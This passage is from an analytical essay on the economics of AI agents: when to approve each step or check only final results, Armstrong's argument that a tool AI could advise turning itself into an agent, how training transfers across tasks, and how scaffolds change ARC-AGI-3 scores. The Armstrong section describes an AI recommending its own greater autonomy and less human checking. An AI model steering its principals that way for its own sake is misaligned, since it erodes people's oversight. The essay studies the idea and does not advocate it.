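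The objection does hold against a stronger version of Gwern's view, that agents also tend to gain ever more agency. The owner of a trading program wants it to trade without asking, but does not want it to decide who it makes money for or which laws apply. Similarly, an insurer can gain from a system that pays claims by itself, but not from one that sets its own payment rules. The economic argument supports giving systems more autonomy in carrying out a goal, not giving them goals of their own.

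### An illustration of what approval costs

A calculation with invented numbers shows when approving every step of an AI system's work takes more of a person's time than checking only the finished task. Suppose the system does a task of 20 steps and gets each step right with probability p. If a person approves every step, which takes 3 minutes each time, and the AI repeats a step until it is right, each step needs 1/p attempts on average, so the person spends about 20 × 3/p = 60/p minutes. If the person checks only the finished task, which takes 15 minutes, and the AI starts over when anything is wrong, the person spends about 15/p²⁰ minutes, because all 20 steps are right with probability p²⁰.

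If the AI gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, a person spends 61 minutes approving every step or 18 minutes checking only the end. At p = 0.90, approving every step takes 67 minutes and checking only the end takes 123, because the AI needs about eight attempts to get through all 20 steps without an error. The two methods take the same time when p¹⁹ = 1/4, which is near p = 0.93. A moderate gain in reliability, from 90% to 99% per step, therefore turns full autonomy from the slower choice into one that saves more than two thirds of the person's time.

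A person could also check after every five steps and, if there is a mistake, send the AI back only to the last check. If checking five steps takes 5.5 minutes, a linear interpolation between 3 minutes for one step and 15 for twenty, the total for twenty steps is about 22/p⁵ minutes.

| Chance that a step is right | Approve every step (minutes) | Check every five steps (minutes) | Check only the end (minutes) |
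|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 67 | 37 | 123 |
| 0.93 | 65 | 32 | 64 |
| 0.95 | 63 | 28 | 42 |
| 0.99 | 61 | 23 | 18 |

On these numbers, checking only at the end is the cheapest of the three once p exceeds about 0.975. Below that, occasional checks are much cheaper than the other two. With occasional checks, the person still makes some decisions during the task, but far fewer than an adviser's user would.

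An experiment in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) supports the middle option. The researchers first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as booking trips and processing invoices. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, they usually read the whole record from the start to find the first mistake, then explained the correction and waited while the agent redid the rest. The researchers built a model that adds up the time these steps take and picks the checkpoints with the lowest expected total. They tested it on 48 people supervising simulated agents that made preset errors. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The saving is smaller than the table might suggest, but it was measured with real people, who had to find the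 errors as well as notice them.

### When the assumptions fail

The illustration assumes that failures are independent, that the final check catches them, and that mistakes along the way do no harm. It also treats the AI's time as free.

Failures are often correlated. If the AI misreads a policy clause, it may misread it on every attempt, and then starting again won't help until someone explains the clause. The final check is also less reliable than the formula implies. Gwern points out that people check a tool's answers less carefully the more they trust it, and lose the skill to check them well. This weakens the case for human approval as much as the case for agents, because a director who approves everything without reading it makes the work more expensive but no safer.

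The assumption about harm matters most. At p = 0.99, checking only the end result saves 42 minutes per task but leads to an average of 0.22 failed attempts per task. The saving disappears if each failed attempt does damage worth more than about 190 minutes of the person's time, assuming that step-by-step approval would have prevented it. Deleting a draft letter does much less damage than that, and sending $20,000 to the wrong account does much more.

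*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains a simple model of when to let an AI system act without review. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of one review, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is then c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa). If errors do not spread, it is best to review every action when h is greater than c, and none otherwise. If they do spread, reviewing only some actions can be best. In the model's examples, the best share of unreviewed actions is 78% when h is about a third of c, 8% when h is 80% of c, and zero when h is greater than c. The model is conceptual and does not use estimates from real workplaces, but it explains why a firm might reasonably let a system write letters freely but require review before every payment the same system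 makes.

The burden of an approval request also depends on when it arrives. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analyses reports from users of OpenClaw, an agent program. These users did not mind checking before or after a run, but they disliked requests to approve a step they had already authorised and requests that appeared where they could not answer them. One user's only rule for supervision was that nothing goes out without a human. In the claims office, this rule would mean leaving the AI alone until it has a payment or a letter ready to send.

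### Chains of tasks with one check at the end

Economists have arrived at the same formula in a model of whole jobs. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the output. AI can also do a "chain" of consecutive steps while a person checks only the last. The expected human time for a chain is the time needed to check the final step, divided by the product of the success probabilities of all the steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds with probability p and the check takes 15 minutes, the expected time is 15/p²⁰ minutes.

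In this model, people can end up giving AI a step that they do better themselves. One example has three steps. The first takes a person 25 minutes either to do or to check, and AI gets it right 95% of the time. The second takes 6 minutes by hand, and AI gets it right only 30% of the time. The third takes 8 minutes by hand or 4 minutes to check, and AI gets it right 90% of the time. If each step is considered separately, a person should do the first two and use AI for the third, which takes 25 + 6 + 4/0.9, or 35.4 minutes. Letting AI do all three and checking only the last step takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. AI does the second step badly, but a person who took it over would also have to do or check the first.

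The example generously assumes that a 4-minute check of the last step will reveal any error in the first step, which takes 25 minutes to check on its own. If the final check took more than about 9 minutes, the chain would lose its advantage over the 35.4-minute arrangement. Chains therefore suit work where mistakes show up in the result, such as a program that fails its tests, much better than work where they can stay hidden, such as a claims decision based on a misread policy, where the final letter can look perfect.

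Demirer and colleagues also find that the order of the work matters. They describe a workflow with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the firm does best without AI, and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two steps that suit AI are adjacent, AI can do both with one check, and the work takes about 24 minutes.

Better AI can therefore have little effect on how a firm organises work for a while and then change it suddenly, so a firm that sees little value in agents one year could sensibly hand them a whole process the next. In a two-step example, a firm uses no AI while the measure of AI quality is below 0.5, uses it for only the easy step up to about 0.92, and has it do both steps in a row above that. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which small changes in the ability of the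 worker or the AI cause abrupt switches between doing the work by hand, delegating it with checks, and delegating it without checks.

In the data so far, AI performs only short chains of tasks. Demirer and colleagues combined records of how people used the chatbot Claude with a database of the tasks in American occupations, and had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. Runs of consecutive AI-executed tasks averaged 1.45 tasks. In a second dataset, of business processes that practitioners had put in order themselves, the average was 1.16. Both averages were higher than chance would produce. A task was also about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be AI-executed if the task next to it was, after adjustments for the type of occupation or activity. These associations fit the model but don't prove that chaining causes the pattern. The usage records come from chatbot conversations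 that Anthropic published in 2025, so they provide little evidence about the longer runs that newer agents can manage.

### When the best advice is to stop asking for advice

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool AI could recommend that it be made an agent. Suppose someone asks it for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else its owner has. For almost any goal, Armstrong argued, the best plan would then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan could instead have people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, which would amount to nearly the same thing.

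One commenter replied that a tool told to do a finite task and then stop would not create an agent, because the agent would keep running. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does but not what the plan contains. Other commenters noted that compilers and contact managers have never become agents, and that Google Maps gives people directions to the place they asked for. But those programs search a very small set of plans, none of which includes changing how people use the program, while a general adviser to a business has no such restriction.

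Armstrong's argument also applies in an ordinary office, without a grand goal or a superintelligent AI. Suppose the directors of a claims office ask an AI how to spend less time on routine cases, and the AI gets each step right 99% of the time. Going by the table above, it should advise them to let it finish each case and check the result at the end. A good human consultant would recommend the same, with no hidden motive. At 90% reliability, or with large payments at stake, honest advice would be to keep more checks, so "almost any goal" is too strong. The directors can also forbid plans that give the AI more autonomy, though they would then spend more time on approvals. Forbidding such plans is harder if autonomy grows by the small steps that Karnofsky described, since, as another commenter noted, each can seem like a good idea at the time.

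### Whether acting also makes a system more capable

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that an agent can imitate any tool, because it can choose to do nothing except answer questions. The best agent should therefore be at least as capable as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is useless. The essay then lists places where choosing actions improves learning. A neural network can choose which part of its input to concentrate on and how long to compute. During training, a program can choose which examples to learn from, and another can search for better network designs. A system can also run experiments outside the computer.

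A system that can choose its data may need far less of it. Suppose a surveyor rejects every item above some price between $0 and $1,000, and a program has to find that price. If the program can choose which item to ask about next, it can halve the range each time and find the price to the nearest dollar in ten questions. With randomly chosen items, it would need roughly a thousand.

Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. In self-play it could try positions that no human game contained. Programs that learn only from human games can have serious trouble with "ladders", long forced sequences that rarely appear in the data because good players see that the result is bad and avoid playing them out.

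Much of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A translator that concentrates on one part of a sentence is still a tool, and reinforcement learning can produce bounded services, as Drexler pointed out. Once a system is in use, acting helps only when the system needs something it lacks, as when an estimator could ask the claimant for a closer photograph of the moss. Gwern also admits that these methods are harder to build, may need much more computing power, and can need more data overall.

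The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees at a more basic level, about where ability comes from. He accepts that agents which drive, trade and write code are useful, and does not think that people must always stay in the loop, but he sees tools and agents as specialists more than competitors. He thinks the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a model to predict a fixed body of data, because nobody could make trillions of small adjustments to a model if it had to act and wait for a reward each time. On this account, nearly all of an agent's intelligence comes from its underlying predictor, which does not itself act. He described a chatbot or trading agent built on GPT-4 as an "intelligence forklift", a large predictor that took 99.9% of the computing power, with a thin layer on top that directs it.

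### What training on long tasks has changed

Since 2024, developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning on long tasks, in which a model works with real tools and an automatic test supplies the reward. The 99.9% figure no longer holds everywhere. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, the company used 20 times as much reinforcement learning for this coding agent as for its predecessor, on the same pretrained model. This later stage used more computing power than pretraining the base model.

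However, computing power is a poor measure of what a model learns, as Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI, argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts. If an agent produces a million tokens during a long task and then learns only whether it passed or failed, it gets at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning on such tasks yields about a millionth as much information per unit of computing as pretraining, and the gap grows as tasks get longer. This estimate supports Barak, but it does not settle how much ability each stage adds, because a few bits can matter a lot if they concern the right decisions.

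Experiments give a more direct comparison. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained at Tencent to work in a terminal, where programmers type commands. The longest tasks took 300 or more commands. The starting model solved 43.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Training on examples of successful work raised this to 49.4%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 64.0%. The model learned more from its own attempts than from imitation, as Gwern would have predicted. But an earlier run that rewarded only passing or failing had never beaten the imitation stage, which fits Ord's point. The successful run based the reward on how many separate checks each attempt passed. It also changed other parts of the training, so the more detailed reward may not explain the whole difference.

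Training by imitation is much faster. In one comparison in *Agentic-DPO* (2026), a training step that required fresh attempts at a task took 13.6 times as long as a step of plain imitation. A compromise that trains the model to prefer an expert's choice over a worse one took only 1.6 times as long. However, this method can teach only about situations in the expert's records, and the model's own mistakes may lead it into others. Office agents face the equivalent of AlphaGo's ladders, such as a half-completed payment, which wouldn't appear in a competent clerk's records.

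The large predictor still matters. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes how Cursor gave an existing model more pretraining on code and then applied reinforcement learning. Better prediction in the first stage led to better agent performance after the second. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the best share of computing power to devote to reinforcement learning rises with the total available, from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. If that holds for much larger models, which is uncertain, both stages will matter, and training models to act will take a growing share of the computing power.

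Researchers also disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a capability as new if the trained model can solve a task that the original model would never solve, however many times it tried. If both can solve the task but the trained model succeeds more often on a single attempt, the paper counts this as a gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning has let models do some tasks that no amount of extra computing during use would have let them do before, largely because they learned to make good use of longer work. That extra length adds to the cost of every task. In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Ord calculates that matching the gain from 100 times more computing during use takes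 about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI doubts the 10,000 figure because it rests on a few points from charts with one unnumbered axis, and because training methods have probably improved since.

This dispute matters less to the value of AI labour than it seems. Even if Barak is right that the predictor contains nearly all the ability, training that only makes it dependable can raise p from 0.90 to 0.99. In the illustration, that cuts the time required by checking only the end from 123 minutes to 18. A firm can use an agent that completes a task in four of five attempts far more profitably than one that completes it in one of eight.

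If the most capable models were trained on long tasks with real tools, a firm that wants only advice will probably buy one of them and withhold the tools. Its adviser is then an agent without permission to act, and the firm can grant that permission as soon as approving its suggestions costs more than it saves.

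## How far ability at one task carries over to others

A firm that buys one leading model for all its work needs that model to be good at many tasks. The cost of developing such a model depends on transfer, which is improvement on one task from training on another.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office job consists of 200 tasks and that training a model to do any one of them costs $1 million. If learning one task doesn't help with the others, training a model to do the whole job costs $200 million. If each task after the first needs only a tenth of the training, because the model has already learned most of what the task requires, the total is about $21 million ($1 million + 199 × $0.1 million).

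Transfer matters most for rare tasks. If a task takes up 2 million hours of paid work a year, spending $1 million to train an AI for it comes to 50 cents an hour in the first year. If the task takes up only 2,000 hours, the same training comes to $500 an hour, and people will keep doing the task. Weak transfer therefore favours narrow systems for common tasks, with people doing the rest, while strong transfer makes a broad AI worker cheap.

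### Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others

Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests given to many models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranked models by their scores on each of 17 benchmarks (15 according to its description of the method) and compared the rankings for every pair of benchmarks with at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.73, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the opposite order. For example, five models would have a correlation of 0.7 if the third-best at maths were the best at coding, the best and second-best at maths came second and third at coding, and the other two ranked the same in both.

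Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. A model's rank on one maths test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another maths test.

These figures probably overstate how much ability is shared, because some of the benchmarks cover models released years apart. Suppose three models from 2022 and three from 2026 take a maths test and a coding test, and all the new models beat all the old ones on both. Within each generation, the models' order on coding is the reverse of their order on maths. The rank correlation is then −1 within each generation but +0.54 across all six models.

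Real data have the same problem. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Epoch AI notes that current models do differ on this measure and on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. A firm choosing a model compares only current ones, so a high score in one subject may be a weaker guide to the others than a correlation of 0.73 suggests.

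### Deep and contingent worlds

Principal component analysis is a common way to estimate how many separate abilities lie behind a set of benchmark scores. The first component is a weighted sum of each model's scores, with the weights chosen to spread the models as far apart as possible. The second is another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences between models, and so on.

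If the same models do well on every test, the first principal component accounts for nearly all the variance (spread) in the scores. For K tests with equal variance and the same positive correlation r between every pair, its share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. With four tests, the share is 92.5% if r = 0.9 but still 25% if the tests are uncorrelated, so interpreting it requires knowing the number of tests.

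In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half the variance in benchmark scores. Its main weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, across tests as different as graduate-level science questions and computer-aided design. Epoch estimated many missing scores from similar cases, which probably makes the benchmarks look a little more alike than they are.

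The second component is barely larger than random data of the same shape would produce, but its weights follow a recognisable pattern. They are positive for tests in which a model does office tasks or operates a computer, and negative for tests of vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, which explains the "Claudiness" in the title.

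Epoch AI describes two kinds of world that could produce such a large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take their own work to improve, but developers do all of this work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

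Benchmark scores would look much the same whether or not ability at one task carried over to others. If a developer spends a year training its next model on maths problems, programming exercises and insurance cases, the new model will probably score higher on all three, even if practice in one subject did nothing for the others.

Distinguishing the two worlds requires cases where a developer worked on one ability and neglected another. Claudiness may be such a case, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch AI treats this as only slight evidence for the contingent world. The weakness in maths also did not last. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Anthropic may have trained Claude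 harder on maths, or improvement elsewhere may have carried over, and the scores do not distinguish these explanations either.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that the common factor has weakened since reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in late 2024. He grouped models by release date and repeated the analysis on the same four tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths and short programs.

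| Release dates | Models | Average correlation between tests | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The drop to 64% is based on four models, so a single unusual model could cause most of it. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so even unrelated scores would give a share of at least 33%. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. By then, most new models also scored near the maximum on some of the tests. The small differences that remain are partly noise, which lowers correlations even if abilities are as closely linked as before.

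When Krakauer instead added models one at a time in order of release, the share never fell below 90% and ended at 93%. But this method compares 2025 models with much older ones, so it has the same problem as Epoch AI's correlations. His most direct correction was to subtract each test's average improvement over time and analyse what was left. On five tests and nineteen models, this reduced the share from 90% to 77%. The common factor therefore remains after correcting for release dates, and in this small sample its share is still larger than the 40 to 60% usually found in human intelligence tests.

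Krakauer also removed the first component to look for groups of abilities beneath the general factor. Competition maths still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and arithmetic with programming, but most other pairs became negatively correlated. These negative correlations are weaker evidence of specialisation than they look. If the first component weights five tests about equally, removing it forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, and Krakauer reports −0.24. The two positive correlations are more informative, because removing the component does not force any pair to correlate positively.

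The common factor may simply reflect model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted several statistical models to scores from a large public leaderboard of language models. The usual factor analysis produced one dominant factor that closely tracked the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Kearns also fitted an alternative model in which size affects a set of abilities, which in turn affect the scores. This model had no dominant factor, and it predicted scores on held-out tests more accurately than a method based on principal components.

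If model size is the explanation, broad ability could still add little to a developer's costs, since making a model larger improves it at many tasks together. However, larger models usually also learn from more text on more subjects, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from the wider range of things they have practised.

Epoch AI's index combines 41 benchmarks into one score, with separate versions for software engineering and maths. An August 2026 extension replaces the single scale with four, which measure abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work on long tasks, and performance on older question-and-answer tests. One reason for the change is that a single scale can't rank people and models correctly on both abstract puzzles and graduate science questions. Ordinary people score almost perfectly on many of the puzzles and close to chance on the science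 questions, while many models do the opposite.

The four scales predict missing scores much better than one does. But only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the analysis gave stable scales only after its designers added assumptions, such as that a new release usually improves on the previous one in its family. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently. The figures therefore don't establish how many abilities exist. Still, they suggest that a model can be very broad without having the human mix of abilities, which employers designed most jobs around.

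An employer can measure how broadly capable a system is without deciding whether a single ability explains it. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines generality as average performance across tasks, weighted by how often each task comes up. The paper adds that this average hides important differences. Two systems may both succeed on 90% of an insurer's tasks, but one may fail only on the hardest claims while the other sometimes fails on trivial ones. The first is much easier to supervise because the insurer knows which cases to check.

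### What happens when a model trains on one subject

A more direct way to study transfer is to train a model on one subject and test it on others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) began by testing more than twenty existing models that developers had trained to reason. Most of those that had become good at maths had not improved as much in other subjects. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried more of their gains over to other subjects than models trained to imitate worked solutions.

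Existing models differ in many ways besides their training method, so Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled comparison, training copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same maths problems. Some copies imitated correct solutions written by a stronger model. Another copy wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent. For imitation, it shows only the method, of the two tested, that scored higher on maths.

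| Test | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
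| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both produced a large gain in maths, but imitation made the model worse at programming, conversation and following instructions. Reinforcement learning improved programming by about eleven points and did not make the model worse at the other two. Its gain in following instructions was less than one point, which is better evidence that the model kept its existing ability than that the training transferred. Planning improved enormously under both methods. A model is unlikely to learn that much about planning from maths problems, so it probably had much of the ability already and learned to work through a question and state an answer.

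Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index, the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain in maths. If a model's maths score rises from 40 to 60 (a 50% gain) and its other scores rise from 50 to 55 (a 10% gain), the index is 20%. The index can mislead when a starting score is very low, so the individual test scores are a better guide. One of the imitation models had an index of 742% on other reasoning tests, mainly because its planning score rose from 10.7 to 69.3 while its maths score hardly improved.

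The methods probably give different results because reinforcement learning starts from what the model already writes. It makes successful attempts more likely and leaves most other behaviour unchanged. Imitation pulls the model towards another system's way of writing, including details that have nothing to do with maths. Huan and colleagues found that the model's internal activity on maths problems shifted less than half as much under reinforcement learning as under imitation. The words whose probability changed most were logical connectives such as "but" and "so", which are useful in any subject.

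Skills learned by imitation sometimes transfer, especially to closely related tasks. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained small models to find counterexamples to mathematical statements and then tested them on ordinary maths problems. The paper attributes the transfer to the reinforcement learning stage, but on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, imitation raised the score from 13% to 55% and reinforcement learning then added ten points.

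Later experiments suggest that transfer is easier in some directions than in others. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning on maths, science, logic or puzzles. The model's score on competition maths rose by about 20 points whichever subject it was trained on, with the largest gain from maths and the smallest from puzzles. Its science score rose somewhat with training on other subjects. Its logic and puzzle scores rose mainly with training on logic and puzzles.

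*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) found a similar imbalance when models learned to pick the best of several proposed answers. Practice at picking maths answers also helped models pick programs, but practice with programs helped little with maths. The paper attributes this to the less reliable feedback that tests of a program give. A faulty program can pass a short list of tests, while a maths answer is usually either right or wrong.

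For office work, the most relevant imbalance is between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, such as writing a letter to an angry claimant. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied both the questions a model practised on and whether its reward came from a verifier, which checks an answer, or a reward model, which estimates how good people would find a response. Training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved maths and code almost as much as training on maths with a verifier. But open-ended writing improved substantially only with a reward model, and it improved more when the practice questions were more open-ended. With a verifier, progress levelled off whichever questions the model practised on.

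These experiments suggest that almost any reinforcement learning improves a model's maths, probably because the base models had already learned much of it in pretraining and only needed to use it more reliably. This kind of transfer is limited, and it may not help with a task that the pretraining text barely covered. The studies also used small models, mostly from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The largest models may transfer more between subjects, but outsiders cannot run the same experiments on them.

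On this evidence, an insurer should not assume that a model that is very good at maths will judge disputed claims well. Someone would first have to define good judgement in such cases, and the developer would then have to reward it in training.

### Buying practice for particular industries

Developers' spending is indirect evidence of how far ability transfers between tasks in their largest models. Epoch AI reports that they are investing heavily in specialised data, including reinforcement learning environments for particular industries. An environment is a simulated workplace with tasks and a way to score the results. One for insurance might contain invented policies, photographs and emails, a payment system that moves no real money, and the correct payment for each claim. A model could attempt thousands of claims and receive a reward for each one it settled correctly.

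If practice on software carried over fully to insurance, developers would have little reason to pay for a simulated claims office. Epoch AI therefore considers these purchases stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness is. But the purchases don't rule out strong transfer. A developer might buy environments in many industries because it expects the variety to teach skills, such as noticing a missing document, that also work in others. It might also want the last few percentage points of reliability in industries with rich customers.

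Even if ability at one task carries over little to others, AI need not stay narrow. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to training models on everything, as long as developers can find the data and pay for the computing. The range of tasks AI can do would then grow with investment, and each improvement would have to be paid for separately. AI would learn common, well-documented work first. It might take years to learn a task that only a few hundred people do, if the task has no simulated version and few written records.

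A clean test to distinguish the two worlds would use tasks unlike anything the models have trained on. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on such a test follow the general factor, but notes that outsiders do not know what the models have trained on, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual.

### ARC-AGI-3, a test without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of general intelligence, has tried to get around this problem by inventing games for its tests. At each step of a game in its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, launched in March 2026, an AI system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. The system is not told the rules or the aim, so it has to work out what the objects are, what each action does and what counts as winning.

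The score depends on efficiency as well as success, so a system that wins by trying everything scores poorly. The score compares the number of actions the system used on each level with the number a person needed when first playing the game. A score of 100% means the system completed every level of every game at least as efficiently as that human baseline.

People can solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games, but the best frontier model scored 0.51% at launch (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). By July the best verified score was 7.78%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the same setup in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026), and Faisal put its score at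 81.2% in December.

Within nine months, models went from failing almost completely at unfamiliar games to playing them about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model worked out each game's mechanics, wrote them down as logical rules in its own shorthand, and used the rules to plan.

This matters for breadth because the model learns the game while playing it. The calculation with 200 tasks assumed that a developer must pay for training before a model can do a new task. A system that can learn an unfamiliar task while doing it needs no such training, so the only expense for a rare task is the computing used while learning. In the claims office, such a system might handle the first claim for a broken solar panel by reading the policy, asking the installer questions and checking its estimate against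 the reply. If it kept its notes, the next such claim would cost less to handle.

Two things weaken the case for a deep world. First, ARC Prize published sample games with the benchmark, so developers could have practised on similar games, and the rapid rise from 0.51% could reflect either deliberate practice or a general improvement. Second, the games are small and closed. Nothing changes unless the player acts, every action has a definite effect, and the game registers success when it happens, but few disputed insurance claims have any of these properties.

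### How much of the score belongs to the scaffold

GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes between requests. Astra scored 99.9% when ARC Prize ran it with a "Provider Adapter", which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

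The difference is like that between a clerk who can keep thinking about a case and one who, after each letter, forgets everything except a page of notes. The second clerk may be just as clever, but will repeat work and miss connections that aren't in the notes.

The adapter affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score at maximum effort on the standard setup. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less, at $18,817 against $26,098. On games that Astra solved under both setups, the adapter reduced token use by 49%.

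Astra cost more to run on the standard setup when its reasoning effort was lowered. At medium effort, it scored 38.6% and cost $48,090. The cost rose because Astra needed many more moves, and each move required another call to the model. A firm that buys less reasoning per step to save money can therefore end up paying more for a worse result.

Other models show similar gaps. By Faisal's figures, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with an adapter, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Comparisons that mix the two setups can be badly misleading. Constantin points out that many reports, including her own outlet's, set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra had the adapter. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in a few months. Sol was also better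 than its score implied. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how keeping Sol's reasoning and compressing long conversations tripled its result.

Whether these gains count as evidence of transfer depends on what the scaffold contributes. Preserving reasoning and compressing conversations would help an agent with an insurance claim or a software project as much as with a game. If they raise a score from 62.7% to 99.9%, the model could already learn the games, and the standard setup was keeping it from fully using that ability.

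Some scaffolds add more. Schema, built by Zeng and colleagues, has the model decide which parts of the grid are objects, write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything it has seen, and use the program to plan its moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, this raised the score on the public games to 99% without changing the models. But Zeng and colleagues used the stronger model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, and anyone designing a scaffold can study the public games beforehand. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its own agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

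A small, compressed model can also do well with enough engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet connection. No part of the model was trained on the test games. Each agent tried a few actions at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and potentially reusable programs. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than any single component.

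The habits that such scaffolds enforce are useful for much more than games, but designers chose them for a world with fixed rules that a program can capture. A scaffold for handling disputed claims would need other habits, such as asking the claimant what happened before settling on an explanation. If engineers have to work out the right habits for each kind of job, firms will still have to pay to extend AI to each one, though building a scaffold would usually be much cheaper than training a model.

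The gap also complicates the correlation studies, which treat a score as a property of the model. GPT-6 Astra's score changed by 37 points while the model stayed the same. If one company's models run with better scaffolds on several tests, their scores on those tests will rise together, and a factor analysis will attribute the shared rise to general ability. Employers buy the model and scaffold together, so the adapted score is often more useful to them, provided the scaffold also suits their work.

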